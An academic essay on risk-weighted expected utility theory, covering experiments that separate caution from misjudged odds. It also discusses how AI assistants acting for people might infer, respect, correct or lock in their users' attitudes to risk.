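Someone who maximises risk-weighted expected utility (REU), squaring the probability of the better prize and valuing money linearly, is hard to tell apart from an expected utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of money. The REU maximiser values a chance p of winning x dollars, and otherwise nothing, at p²x dollars. For the other person, the gamble has an expected utility of p√x, so it is also worth p²x dollars. They therefore agree about every gamble with a single prize, a kind often used in experiments on risk. We can separate them by replacing the "nothing" with a smaller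 prize. If a coin flip pays $100 on heads and $36 on tails, the REU maximiser values it at 36 + (0.25 × 64) = $52. For the person with square-root utilities, it has an expected utility of (10 + 6)/2 = 8, so it is worth $64.

A person may have both a curved risk function and an unusual belief. Neth shows how to measure the two together once we know her utilities. He starts from Frank Ramsey's 1926 proposal to infer a person's probability for an event E from the odds at which she would bet on it. This works for expected utility maximisers, but for an REU maximiser we can infer only r(P(E)) from the odds, which depends on both her belief about E and her caution.

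Suppose she values every dollar equally and would pay $16 for a bet that wins $100 if it rains tomorrow, and $36 for one that wins $100 if it doesn't. Ramsey's method would give her probabilities of 16% and 36%, which total only 52%. Neth's method starts with a lottery she considers fair. If she doesn't care which of a hundred tickets carries a prize, she must think each is equally likely to win, however cautious she is. We then ask how many winning tickets would make a bet on the lottery as attractive to her as the bet on rain. If the answer is 40, she thinks rain has a 40% chance. Her price for the 40 tickets is also $16, so r(0.4) = 0.16. Repeating this for other numbers of tickets fills in the rest of the curve, though determining it exactly would take infinitely many steps.

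### The person who misreads every chance

Neth's method assumes that the person follows REU theory, and this assumption can hide a mistake. Imagine someone who values every dollar equally and reads every stated 50% as 25%. If she hears that a coin is fair, she values a $100 prize at $25 whether it is on heads or tails. Like an REU maximiser who believes the coin is fair, she doesn't care which side carries the prize. Neth's method therefore attributes to her a correct belief about the coin and a risk function with r(0.5) = 0.25, although she has misunderstood the odds.

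Some misreadings can be detected from her choices. If she squares the probability of each prize separately, she values a 50% chance of $100 at $25, but a 25% chance of $100 together with a 25% chance of $104 at $12.75. The second gamble dominates the first, so no REU maximiser would value it less. But if she squares the chance of getting at least each amount, she values every gamble exactly as an REU maximiser with r(p) = p² does, so no choice among gambles with stated odds could distinguish the two.

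Neth mentions the principle of charity, by which we interpret people so that their behaviour makes sense. On this principle, we might attribute her choice to caution about a fair coin, which may be reasonable, rather than to a belief that heads and tails each have a 25% chance, which makes little sense. But people do misunderstand probabilities, and she might never think about both sides of the coin at once. We can't find out whether her choice was a mistake by deciding to interpret her as someone who doesn't make this kind of mistake.

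### Asking about the odds

We could ask the person how many of 100 flips she would expect to win. Someone who maximises risk-weighted expected utility (REU) would say 50, and someone who misjudges the chance of winning as 25% would say 25. This is a better test than asking for the probability, because someone who has been told that the chance is 50% can repeat the number without understanding it.

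| Question | r(p) = p² | Thinks heads has a 25% chance | Square-root utility | Reads 50% as 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of $100 on heads | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Value of $100 on tails | $25 | $75 | $25 | $25 |
| Value of $100 on heads, $36 on tails | $52 | $52 | $64 | $52 |
| Heads expected in 100 flips | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

Economists often pay people for accurate answers, but caution can then affect the answers again. Suppose a woman with r(p) = p² thinks an event has a 70% chance. She will receive $100 minus $100 times the square of her error, where the truth counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she reports 70%, she gets $91 if it happens and $51 if it doesn't. That gamble is worth 51 + (0.49 × 40) = $70.60 to her. Reporting 50% guarantees her $75, so she reports 50%. An expected utility maximiser who values every dollar equally would report 70%.

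In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) recorded people's understanding of the odds separately from their choices. In their main experiment, 999 online subjects chose between a sure sum and a chance of $30. The sure sum was $1 above the gamble's average payoff in half the choices and $1 below it in the other half, so someone who cared only about averages would take it half the time. Before each choice, two of the three groups had to fill in a table with the probability of drawing each colour of ticket and the amount that colour would pay.

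These subjects filled in 11% of the tables for risky choices incorrectly. They took the sure sum in 75% of cases when the table was right and 67% when it was wrong, so misstated odds can't explain most of their caution. They also tended to choose the riskier option more often when both options' chances of winning were cut to a fifth, a violation of independence known as the common ratio effect. This shift was 15 percentage points with correct tables and 8 with incorrect ones.

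A correct table still doesn't prove that someone used those odds in deciding. Bernheim and colleagues also had the same subjects choose between sums of money that involved no risk but took some arithmetic to compare, so one answer was objectively right. About a quarter of the wrong choices came with correct tables. Some mistakes in the risky choices probably did too, since those choices gave people more to work out.

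### Reasons, formats and explanations

Asking people for their reasons can help distinguish the two. Someone who says she would win half the time but would rather be sure of $40 is describing a strategy like the one Buchak defends. If she says instead that she would probably lose, even though she knows the coin is fair, she is misjudging the probability. But people can misreport their reasons or make them up afterwards.

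Her answers should also stay the same when only the description of the odds changes. A settled risk function gives the same value to a 50% chance, one chance in two and 50 winning tickets out of 100, whereas someone who misreads percentages may still understand tickets. A stable answer is weaker evidence than a changing one, because she might misunderstand all three descriptions. Finally, we could explain the odds, perhaps by letting her watch a hundred flips, and ask again. If her price rises from $25 to $50, a misjudgement is the more likely explanation, although, as in the experiments on revising choices, she may be trying to please whoever is asking.

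Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the variance of random errors fell by 70% as the students reconsidered their answers over two sessions. The students' caution remained, so it probably wasn't just a product of careless answers.

### Weighting without any risk

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024), Ryan Oprea tested more directly whether apparent weighting of probabilities comes from the difficulty of the task. He asked people to value sets of 100 boxes containing money. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. As a lottery, the set paid the contents of one box opened at random. As a "mirror", it paid the average of all the boxes, which was $22.50 for certain.

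With lotteries, the 184 people in the main sample showed the familiar pattern. They paid more than the average payoff for small chances of a gain and less for large ones, and did the reverse with losses. The pattern was about 97% as strong with mirrors, even though mirrors have no probabilities to weight. People who deviated more in one task also tended to deviate more in the other, with a correlation of 0.62, and only 14% showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concluded that much of what economists take for attitudes to risk comes from mistakes in valuing complicated objects.

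Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, object that Oprea's experiment confused people. Three quarters of the subjects made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, median valuations were close to the true value for mirrors but followed the familiar pattern for lotteries. According to the blog Data Colada, 21% of Oprea's subjects gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

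Confusion can produce random answers that look like a risk function. Suppose that half the people asked to value a chance of $25 give its average payoff, and the other half pick a number at random between $0 and $25. The average valuation is $7.50 for a 10% chance and $17.50 for a 90% chance. An analyst who assumed that everyone values each dollar equally would infer r(0.1) = 0.3 and r(0.9) = 0.7, although nobody in the group weights risk.

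In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) points out that the critics' result depends on using medians. Among people who made no comprehension errors, the mean valuations of mirrors still deviated in the familiar direction, and the correlation between the two tasks was about as strong. He adds that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, and that their error rate fell sharply as they went along. But a minority answering at random would shift the means in this direction without changing the median. Random answering could also produce the correlation, since careless people are likely to be careless in both tasks. The reply therefore doesn't establish what causes the remaining pattern.

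Simple choices between two options avoid this problem, because random answers push the share of people choosing each option towards half. But the results conflict. Data Colada describes an experiment by George Wu in which people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones, but only when the risk was real. Oprea cites a study by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries. Bernheim and colleagues at first found similar patterns in risky and riskless choices, but the riskless pattern was much weaker among people who understood that there was no risk. This favours the critics, at least for caution about small sums.

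Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, argues that even if Oprea is right, complexity would explain why people weight probabilities rather than show that they don't. Kahneman and Tversky themselves expected similar distortions outside gambling.

The dispute also concerns a different curve from the one Buchak usually discusses, r(p) = p². Someone with Buchak's curve who values every dollar equally would pay only 25 cents for a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average. Answering at random would raise this price. A person who keeps giving very low prices for small chances is therefore unlikely to be answering at random, though she might be misreading the odds or offering less for anything she finds hard to value.

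### Being unsure what a gamble is worth

Noise may also have sources other than confusion about the instructions. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) propose that people are often unsure which decision is best by their own preferences, and so treat different probabilities as more alike than they are. If so, people who feel less sure should do this more. VoxEU's *Cognitive uncertainty* reports this pattern, with less certain people taking more risks with unlikely gains and fewer with likely ones.

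Bernheim and colleagues found that their subjects were more confident when they chose safely. People took the sure sum in only 43% of the choices they rated below 50 on a 100-point confidence scale, compared with 78% of the others. If low confidence were a sign of error, the gambles would be more suspect than the safe choices. But when asked why they lacked confidence, people most often said that they couldn't know what they would receive, which is true of any gamble and doesn't mean that they had chosen badly.

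In *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, Enke and Graeber (2026) reply that they never offered low confidence as a general test for mistakes. They repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question for those who gave this reason. In 74% of the cases where it was the main reason, people said the risk made them unsure which option was best for them. Enke and Graeber suggest that anomalies linked to such uncertainty may reflect imperfect information rather than mistakes or unusual preferences. On this view, a person might pay $25 for the coin flip one day and $35 the next because she hasn't worked out how much risk she is willing to take. Fitting a single curve to her answers would then make her attitude look more settled than it is.

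### Learning risk attitudes by machine

Preference learners, AI systems that infer what a person wants from her choices or judgements, face a more general form of this difficulty. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) modelled a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. They proved that behaviour alone can't determine the two. The same actions fit a person who pursues her goals perfectly and one who has the opposite goals and always does what serves them worst. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd combinations of reward function and planner are about as simple as the right one. A learner therefore needs assumptions about how people plan, and the three explanations of the coin flip show that even sensible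 assumptions can lead to different conclusions.

In early work, researchers commonly assumed that people maximise expected reward. An algorithm built on this assumption can mistake a driver's caution for a dislike of speed. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) relaxed the assumption by supposing that a person judges each action by its worst expected cost over a set of probability functions. Their algorithm infers both this set and the person's costs from her behaviour. It matched the behaviour of ten people in a simulated driving game better than a model without risk attitudes did.

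We can't tell from the inferred set of probabilities why someone is careful. For the coin flip, r(p) = p² gives the same values as taking the worst case over every chance of heads from 25% to 75%. So the same set could describe a driver who knows the odds and weights them cautiously, or one who doesn't know the odds and avoids relying on them, as Ellsberg's choosers do.

A learner can better tell caution from misjudged odds if it can offer her the bet on tails, describe the odds in another way, or ask how many flips she expects to win. It would also have to allow for random answers, or it might report a risk function for someone who wasn't paying attention. With only her past choices among gambles with stated odds, it might predict her next choice equally well whether she is cautious or misreads the odds, but it couldn't tell whether explaining the odds would change her mind.

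## When should an AI assistant correct a person's attitude to risk?

An AI assistant that invests, books travel or accepts offers for someone has to weigh risks on her behalf. Even if it knows that she understands the odds, and how she weights them, it still has to decide whether to follow that weighting. It could adopt at least four policies:

- act on her own risk function r;
- keep her utilities but weight every chance by its probability, as expected utility theory requires;
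- explain how her choices conflict with the theory, and ask her what to do;
- apply a cautious rule that the developer has fixed in advance for all users.

### The policies in Allais's problems

The REU maximiser from the earlier example has r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Suppose her assistant will choose for her in both of Allais's problems, and the fixed rule is to take whichever option has the lower chance of paying nothing.

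| Policy | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Her own r | A (1 against 0.9901) | D (0.02 against 0.0121) |
| Her utilities without r | B (1.09 against 1) | D (0.20 against 0.11) |
| Explain and ask | Her decision | Her decision |
| Fixed cautious rule | A (0% chance of nothing against 1%) | C (89% chance of nothing against 90%) |

Removing r changes the first choice, and the fixed rule changes the second. The fixed rule's choices, A and C, satisfy the independence axiom, but she would take D over C with or without r. A milder rule would have suited her better. If the developer set r(p) = p³ for everyone and the assistant used her utilities, it would take A and D, as she does. So a developer who wants a cautious default still has to decide how cautious it should be.

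If the assistant asks, her answer will depend partly on how it explains the conflict. Savage's argument might lead her to switch from A to B, or she might still keep A and D. The assistant should give her both his argument and Allais's, because each changed many minds in the Osnabrück experiment and presenting only one would steer her.

The policies also differ in how bad their mistakes would be. By her own weighting, B is worse than A by only 0.0099 units of utility. If that weighting is an error, A is worse than B by 0.09 units. An assistant that multiplied each loss by its probability would take A only if it was more than 90% sure that her caution was a legitimate strategy. Bob values an even chance of $10 at $3. If the bet costs $4, buying it loses him $1 by his own weighting, and declining it loses him $1 if his caution is an error, so the assistant would decline if it was more than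 50% sure that his caution was legitimate. But this calculation isn't neutral, because it weighs the assistant's possible mistakes as an expected utility maximiser would.

### A patient who can't answer

The policy of removing r has a precedent in economics. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes a way to advise people whose stated preferences violate expected utility theory. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) illustrates this method with the example of a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. He has her responses to a survey about hypothetical gambles with her health, but her answers conflict.

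If the patient could talk, the physician would show her the conflicts and let her reconsider. Since she can't, he fits cumulative prospect theory to her answers. This gives him her utilities, a curve for how she weights probabilities, and a number for how much more losses count than gains. He then discards the curve and the extra weight on losses, and picks the treatment with the highest expected utility.

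As a simplified example, suppose the patient values every year of life equally and has the risk function r(p) = p². In the survey, she said ten more years for certain would be as good as an even chance of forty years or immediate death. If forty years has a utility of 1 and death 0, an analyst who assumes she maximises expected utility will give ten years a utility of 0.5. After correcting for her risk function, he will give it r(0.5), or 0.25.

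Now she needs either a drug that guarantees ten years or an operation with a 40% chance of forty years and a 60% chance of death. The drug has the higher expected utility with the uncorrected utilities, by 0.5 to 0.4, but the operation does with the corrected ones, by 0.4 to 0.25. She would refuse the operation herself, because she values it at r(0.4), or 0.16, which is less than the drug's 0.25. The uncorrected method therefore gives the choice she would make, although it misrepresents her caution as a low opinion of the later years. The corrected method measures her utilities accurately but recommends an operation that she would refuse and that would probably kill her.

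Analysts can measure utility by finding the sure outcome that a person values as much as a given gamble, or by fixing the sure outcome and adjusting the gamble's probability until she is indifferent between the two. These methods should agree if she maximises expected utility, but in practice they differ systematically. Bleichrodt and colleagues report that their correction removed the discrepancy in an experiment, which is a good reason to use it when measuring utilities. But once the physician has separated the patient's utilities from her weighting of chances, he needs a further reason to disregard that weighting.

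*Merely Means Paternalist* (2023) describes someone who would correct a person's attitude to risk as a means paternalist, who leaves people's ends alone and corrects only how they pursue them. It notes that she might be tempted to do this if she accepts expected utility theory as the correct standard for choice. Someone who agrees with Buchak that caution can be a reasonable strategy would not see it as an error to correct.

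### Is there a rational chooser underneath?

Infante and colleagues call this general approach preference purification. The analyst treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. They object that this models a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They say its defenders haven't explained how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

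Infante and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Joe, whose choice of food in a cafeteria depends on how prominently the counter displays it. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. The position of the cream cake might still affect his choice, because intelligence and memory don't tell him how much to want cake. Better reasoning might not change a person's caution either. An REU maximiser with unlimited powers of calculation would work out p² correctly and still choose A and D.

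Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, people often fail to pick the cheapest, though they presumably want to pay less. An analyst can rank the tariffs by price without relying on anyone's judgement. Misreading the odds of a gamble resembles choosing the wrong tariff, since the odds can also be checked. But there is no similar way to check how much weight a person should give to a 50% chance.

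One defence of purification doesn't assume an inner agent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats a person's preferences as evidence about her welfare rather than as what her welfare consists in. Flaws such as inattention and exaggerated optimism make that evidence less reliable, so an adviser can discount a choice they caused. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. Hausman's view would let an assistant discount an inattentive choice of A, but it gives no reason to discount a careful one unless weighting probabilities is itself a flaw.

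*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence, based on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how well she reasons). An adviser could then look for a coherent set of preferences without assuming that some part of her had already reasoned its way to them. This answers the objection about the inner agent, but an assistant still needs a standard of coherence. Preferring A and D is incoherent by the axioms of expected utility theory but coherent by Buchak's, so structural rationality supports removing r only if expected utility theory's stricter axioms are the right ones.

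Savage corrected his own choice, using reasoning he accepted, so his example doesn't settle the matter either. Dietrich and colleagues argue that an outsider who wants to correct people by their own standards must identify a faulty step in how they formed a particular preference. Finding that someone has broken an axiom isn't enough, because it doesn't show which choice to change.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a narrower correction, which Dietrich and colleagues also discuss. They would ignore a choice only if the person had misperceived her options. An assistant that followed them would ignore someone's refusal to bet on heads with a fair coin if she thought it landed heads a quarter of the time, but would respect the same refusal from someone who knew the coin was fair. This seems the better model for an assistant, because the assistant can correct beliefs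 about the odds without taking a side in the dispute over r.

### When the assistant doesn't know her attitude

An assistant may have to act before it has learned how cautious a person is. Buchak argues that if we know someone's attitude to risk, we should use it when we choose for him, and if we don't, we should assume he has the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), which OpenAI funded, examines this principle.

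Buchak gives the example of a driver who discovers that the back seatbelts in her carpool aren't working. The driver needs everyone's permission to drive them without seatbelts, but she doesn't need it to stop and fix the belts and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk. Buchak infers that when we choose for a group, we should defer to its most cautious reasonable member.

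Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A financial planner who is more cautious than his client lowers her chance of losing money, but he also lowers her chance of becoming much richer, and she can complain about that too. They think that anyone who assumes exposure to losses is the worse harm is already assuming a strong aversion to risk. The objection is persuasive for money, where forgone gains and losses are the same kind of thing, but less so for the carpool, where the passengers risk injury to avoid a delay.

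Buchak's principle also depends on what counts as "reasonable". Among risk functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ, a larger k is always more cautious, and her formula sets no upper limit on k. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, an assistant takes D in Allais's second problem if k is below about 7.3 and C if it is higher. The developer would have to decide whether a k of 8 is reasonable before the assistant could apply the principle.

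Thoma has raised a related question about whom an artificial agent stands in for. It could act for each user, who faces a particular gamble, or for its designer, who sees the gambles of all users together. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* has a convenient bet for comparing the two, a coin flip that wins $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Like Samuelson's colleague, many people would refuse one flip but accept a hundred. (The study gives the average gain as $250 a flip, but it is $125.)

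Suppose that everyone values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². A single flip is worth −$312.50, so each user would refuse it. A series of a hundred is worth about $7,570. If one person will take all hundred flips, an assistant can accept them without correcting her attitude, because the series is worth taking by her own r. If a hundred users take one flip each, the designer sees the same total, but about fifty of those users lose $750 and the winners don't pay them back. The total therefore can't justify the bet to a user who will face it only once. That user could accept it if the users had agreed to pool their winnings, or if she expected enough similar bets of her own.

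### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two roles for an assistant. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy her attitude to risk. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name is most naturally a proxy. An off-the-shelf tool is a means to good results, so its developer sets or tightly limits its attitude to risk, and the user chooses from a menu. The authors compare such a tool to a retirement plan that offers a few ready-made portfolios.

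Clatterbuck and colleagues connect these roles to the question of whether caution is a value or a way of reasoning. Suppose a financial adviser secretly makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's savings and wins. If the client cares only about money, her caution is a way of reasoning, and she has lost nothing she values. If she also dislikes having such risks taken with her savings, her caution is a value, and she has lost something despite the win. They therefore think that treating caution as a way of reasoning fits a tool, and treating it as a value fits a proxy. But they note that the client could have been wronged even if she lost nothing she valued, like the airport passenger whose friend left too little time. So a developer can't justify ignoring her caution just by classifying it as a way of reasoning.

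They prefer tools partly because anyone's attitude to risk is hard to measure. They conclude from their review of the evidence that people's actual choices are a better guide than their answers about hypothetical gambles. People's general descriptions of their own willingness to take risks are also more reliable than their rankings of lotteries. In one experiment, people became more cautious as the stakes rose when they played for real money, but not when the payoffs were imaginary. Different methods can even give different answers about which of two people is more cautious.

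A simple question about how willing people were to take risks gave better results in a survey of about 22,000 Germans. The answers predicted behaviour in experiments with real payoffs. People's attitudes in different areas of life, such as driving, health and finance, were correlated at about 0.5, so a general answer is informative but far from sufficient. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* therefore proposes asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, sorting them into five classes, and adjusting separately for each area. A travel assistant might get someone who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, and someone who answers 9 or 10 there one hour before.

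This is a sensible way to choose a starting point, but it doesn't reveal r. A traveller who answers 1 might dread missing a flight, overestimate the queues, or give extra weight to small risks. Unless the assistant knows which, it can roughly imitate her, but it can't keep her utilities and remove r. Instructions in ordinary language have a similar limitation. A user could tell a language model to "be risk averse" when it books a restaurant, but such models tend to apply instructions too broadly, so it might be just as cautious when it invests her savings, which she may not want.

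Clatterbuck and colleagues would also limit which attitudes to risk an assistant may adopt. A self-driving car shouldn't copy an owner who likes to exceed the speed limit by 30 miles an hour, and a developer might reasonably refuse to offer a financial assistant that puts all of a user's money into lottery tickets. The researchers give no general test for recklessness, because what counts as reckless depends on the stakes and the setting. Excluding users who love risk isn't enough, because a passenger who is extremely cautious about being late could lead her car to speed, endangering everyone else on the road.

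### What should change the policy

Before choosing among the policies, the assistant should find out whether the person understands the odds. If she refuses a coin flip because she thinks she will probably lose, it should explain that the coin is fair and let her choose again. She has reason to want this correction whichever theory of rational choice is right.

If she understands the odds, has heard the arguments on both sides and still prefers A and D, the assistant should act on her r. The arguments for the sure-thing principle haven't shown that she is irrational, so by removing r the assistant would impose a disputed theory on her in the name of helping her. But her consent doesn't cover risks to other people, and the developer's limits should apply to those.

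If a person accepts the sure-thing principle and regards one of her choices as a slip, the assistant has her permission to correct it. It should still ask which choice she wants to change. Savage changed his choice from D to C, but removing the risk function r from an REU maximiser changes the choice from A to B. An assistant that corrected Savage in the same way could give him B, a gamble he had considered and rejected.

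Asking the person is worthwhile when the stakes are high or the decision is hard to reverse. For small, frequent decisions, the assistant could ask once about all of them together, and apply her r to the whole series of gambles she will actually face. When it can't ask her, as with the unconscious patient, the best evidence of how she would choose is what she has said or done before. I would want much more than evidence that her preferences violate an axiom before sending a patient to an operation she would have refused.

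A fixed cautious default makes most sense when the assistant knows little about the person and a bad outcome would be much harder to repair than a missed opportunity. This is truer of broken seatbelts than of retirement savings. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce an illustration from the broker Charles Schwab in which $10,000 invested in 1970 grows by 2014 to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The aggressive portfolio's largest loss along the way is 44%, against 14% for the conservative one. A saver with decades to recover could end up with much less money if the assistant assumed she couldn't bear the larger loss.

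The assistant can also check its estimate of her attitude to risk as it makes decisions for her. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result, it could tell her that the result had a 20% chance and ask whether she still wants it to make decisions like that one. Her answer tells it more about her attitude to risk than asking how much she liked the result. But someone who has just lost money may answer more cautiously than she did before the bet, and the assistant would then have to decide which of her answers to follow.

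## Should an AI assistant hold a person to an earlier risk plan?

An assistant that follows a person's risk function can get conflicting instructions from her, because she can prefer different choices at different times under the same function. In the Allais tree, the REU maximiser with r(p) = p² plans to take the million, but once she learns that one of tickets 1–11 has come up, she would rather gamble. An assistant that managed her entry could lock in the million before the draw and turn down her later request.

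### What the lock is worth

If she foresees that she will gamble, she would give up to 0.0099 units for the lock, the same amount she would give anyone else to remove the later choice. If one of tickets 1–11 then comes up, she would give up to 0.65 units to have the lock removed, because she values the gamble that much more than the million.

If she can lock in her plan for free, she avoids the losses in this tree that critics cite against the Allais choices. She can accept the early information and its bonus and still take the million, as a resolute chooser does. A naive chooser who accepts the lock can no longer pay to switch back to the gamble.

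But if the assistant's provider charges for the lock, she again follows the dominated strategy in Gustafsson's argument, and the provider collects the fee. If the provider also sells releases from the lock, it could charge a naive customer twice.

### A lock, a fee or a reminder

The assistant could instead let her change the plan after a delay or for a fee, or it could just remind her of the plan and her reasons for it. The table shows what each design would do for her if she pays nothing to set it up:

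| Design | If one of tickets 1–11 comes up | Value to her before the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Lock she can't undo | Takes the million | 1 |
| Fee of 0.7 units for changing | Takes the million | 1 |
| Fee of 0.5 units for changing | Pays the fee and gambles | 0.975 |
| One-day delay before changing | Waits and gambles | 0.990 |
| Reminder that doesn't move her | Gambles | 0.990 |
| Reminder that moves her | Takes the million | 1 |

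A fee stops the REU maximiser from gambling only if it is above 0.65 units, about two thirds of the difference between a million dollars and nothing. A smaller fee leaves her worse off than no fee, because she pays it and gambles anyway. A delay helps someone whose wish to gamble is a passing impulse, but her wish comes from her settled risk function. She will still want to gamble tomorrow, so a delay stops her only if the offer expires first.

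A lock constrains her, because it leaves her no option but to take the million. A large fee also constrains her, by making the gamble too expensive. Only a reminder can leave her resolute, since she could still gamble for free but takes the million because she had planned to. She then has to answer Gustafsson's question of why the plan gives her a reason to act against her present preference. A person who uses a lock doesn't face that question, because she never has to choose against her preference.

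### Plans that people abandon

Many people set limits on their gambling or investing and later ignore them. *A Model of Casino Gambling* (Barberis, 2012) shows that prospect theory predicts this behavior. Suppose a gambler can make up to two even bets of $10 and plans to continue after a win but stop after a loss. The plan gives her a 25% chance of winning $20, a 25% chance of breaking even and a 50% chance of losing $10. If she gives extra weight to small chances of large gains, she may like this plan even though she would refuse a single bet.

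After a win, the next bet gives her an even chance of $20 or nothing. The $20 is no longer unlikely, so it loses its extra weight, and people in prospect theory are cautious about gains. She therefore stops. After a loss, she has an even chance of getting back to zero, and because people in prospect theory take risks to escape losses, she continues. In both cases, she does the opposite of what she planned.

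Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, found this pattern among 187,521 customers of an online brokerage, who mostly made short-term bets on currencies. For every position, customers had to set a loss limit and a gain limit at which the position would close automatically, but they could change either limit later. Of these traders, 46% most often set a loss limit smaller than their gain limit, while 32% most often did the reverse. When a position lost money, traders most often moved the loss limit further away. When it gained, they most often sold before it reached the gain limit. With borrowing included, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points larger than its loss limit and closed with a loss limit 5.46 points larger than its gain limit.

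Traders may have had good reasons to revise their plans, although half of the positions lasted less than about four hours, which left little time for important news. They also knew from the start that they could change the limits, so some may not have chosen them carefully. To rule out these explanations, Heimer and colleagues ran an experiment in which people could bet 50 cents on a fair coin up to 26 times. One group first set limits that they couldn't change. Of those who went on to bet, 84% set a smaller limit for losses than for gains, with averages of $4.20 and $7.99. Another group decided round by round and was over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it.

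In a further experiment, 149 people set betting limits before learning whether the limits would be binding. When the limits weren't binding, 80.7% of those who reached one kept betting. But people were about as willing to start betting with non-binding limits as with binding ones, which Heimer and colleagues call an "illusion of commitment". An assistant that offered only reminders could create the same illusion and draw people into risks they would otherwise have avoided.

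These gamblers differ from the REU maximiser with r(p) = p², who gives small chances less weight than their probability. If she values every dollar equally, a single $10 bet is worth −$5 to her and the two-bet plan −$6.25, so she would never start betting. Heimer and colleagues also found that rank-dependent weighting can't explain the behaviour unless people treat gains and losses differently. The results show that people often abandon plans about risk, but not that people who make the Allais choices do so for the reason the tree suggests.

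### Do people want to be held to their plans?

In the coin experiment, people were 13 percentage points more likely to start betting if they could set binding limits than if they had to decide round by round. Some apparently expected to abandon their plans and wanted to prevent that.

But people also accept commitments for poor reasons. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019), Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they went to the gym often enough over the next four weeks. The conditional payment was never larger, so the only reason to choose it was the pressure to exercise. 64% chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16. They could also choose to receive the $80 only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and 27% to 34% did. About half of those who committed to going more also committed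 to going less.

No one can need commitments both to go more and to go less in order to control herself. Carrera and colleagues attribute much of the demand for these contracts to random errors in judging their value. When the researchers told members how often they had gone in the past, and that members tended to overestimate their future visits, fewer chose the contracts for going more. The researchers estimate that people who took these contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average, even when judged by their long-run preferences rather than by how they felt on the day.

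People also choose commitments that are too weak. For *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered some of 913 people a savings account with fixed instalments. Customers chose their own penalty for missing payments. Of those offered the account, 27% opened one, and 55% of these defaulted and paid between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Most of the defaulters stopped making deposits almost immediately, so they paid the penalty without saving much. Like the fee of 0.5 units in the Allais tree, their penalties were apparently too small to change what they did, though large enough to hurt.

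Saving and exercise test people's self-control rather than their attitudes to risk, but an assistant could still use a check from the gym study. Before locking someone into the million, it could offer to lock her into the gamble instead. If she accepted both offers, she probably didn't understand what a lock does. The assistant should also ask what she expects to want later, since someone who expects to keep her plan doesn't need a lock.

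### The earlier preference or the later one

The person's earlier preference covers the whole lottery, and she formed it for the case that has now arisen. When she set the lock, she asked the assistant to ignore the request she is now making. If the assistant gives in whenever she repeats that request, the lock is useless to anyone who wants one.

The later preference belongs to the person who will live with the result. A promise to someone else binds her partly because the other person is relying on it and can release her. Nobody else is relying on her plan to take the million, and only she can release herself from it, which she now wants to do. She is also applying the risk function she has always had, so she isn't confused or tempted in the way a smoker might be.

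Comparing how much is at stake for her at each time doesn't settle whether to hold her to the plan. Before the draw, the lock is worth 0.0099 units to her. Afterwards, it leaves her 0.65 units worse off if one of tickets 1–11 comes up, an 11% chance. Multiplying that loss by its probability gives 0.072, which favours releasing her. Weighting it by r(0.11) instead gives 0.0079, which favours holding her to the plan. The answer depends on how much an 11% chance should count, which Buchak and her critics dispute. The comparison also counts tickets 1–11 twice, because her earlier valuation already includes them.

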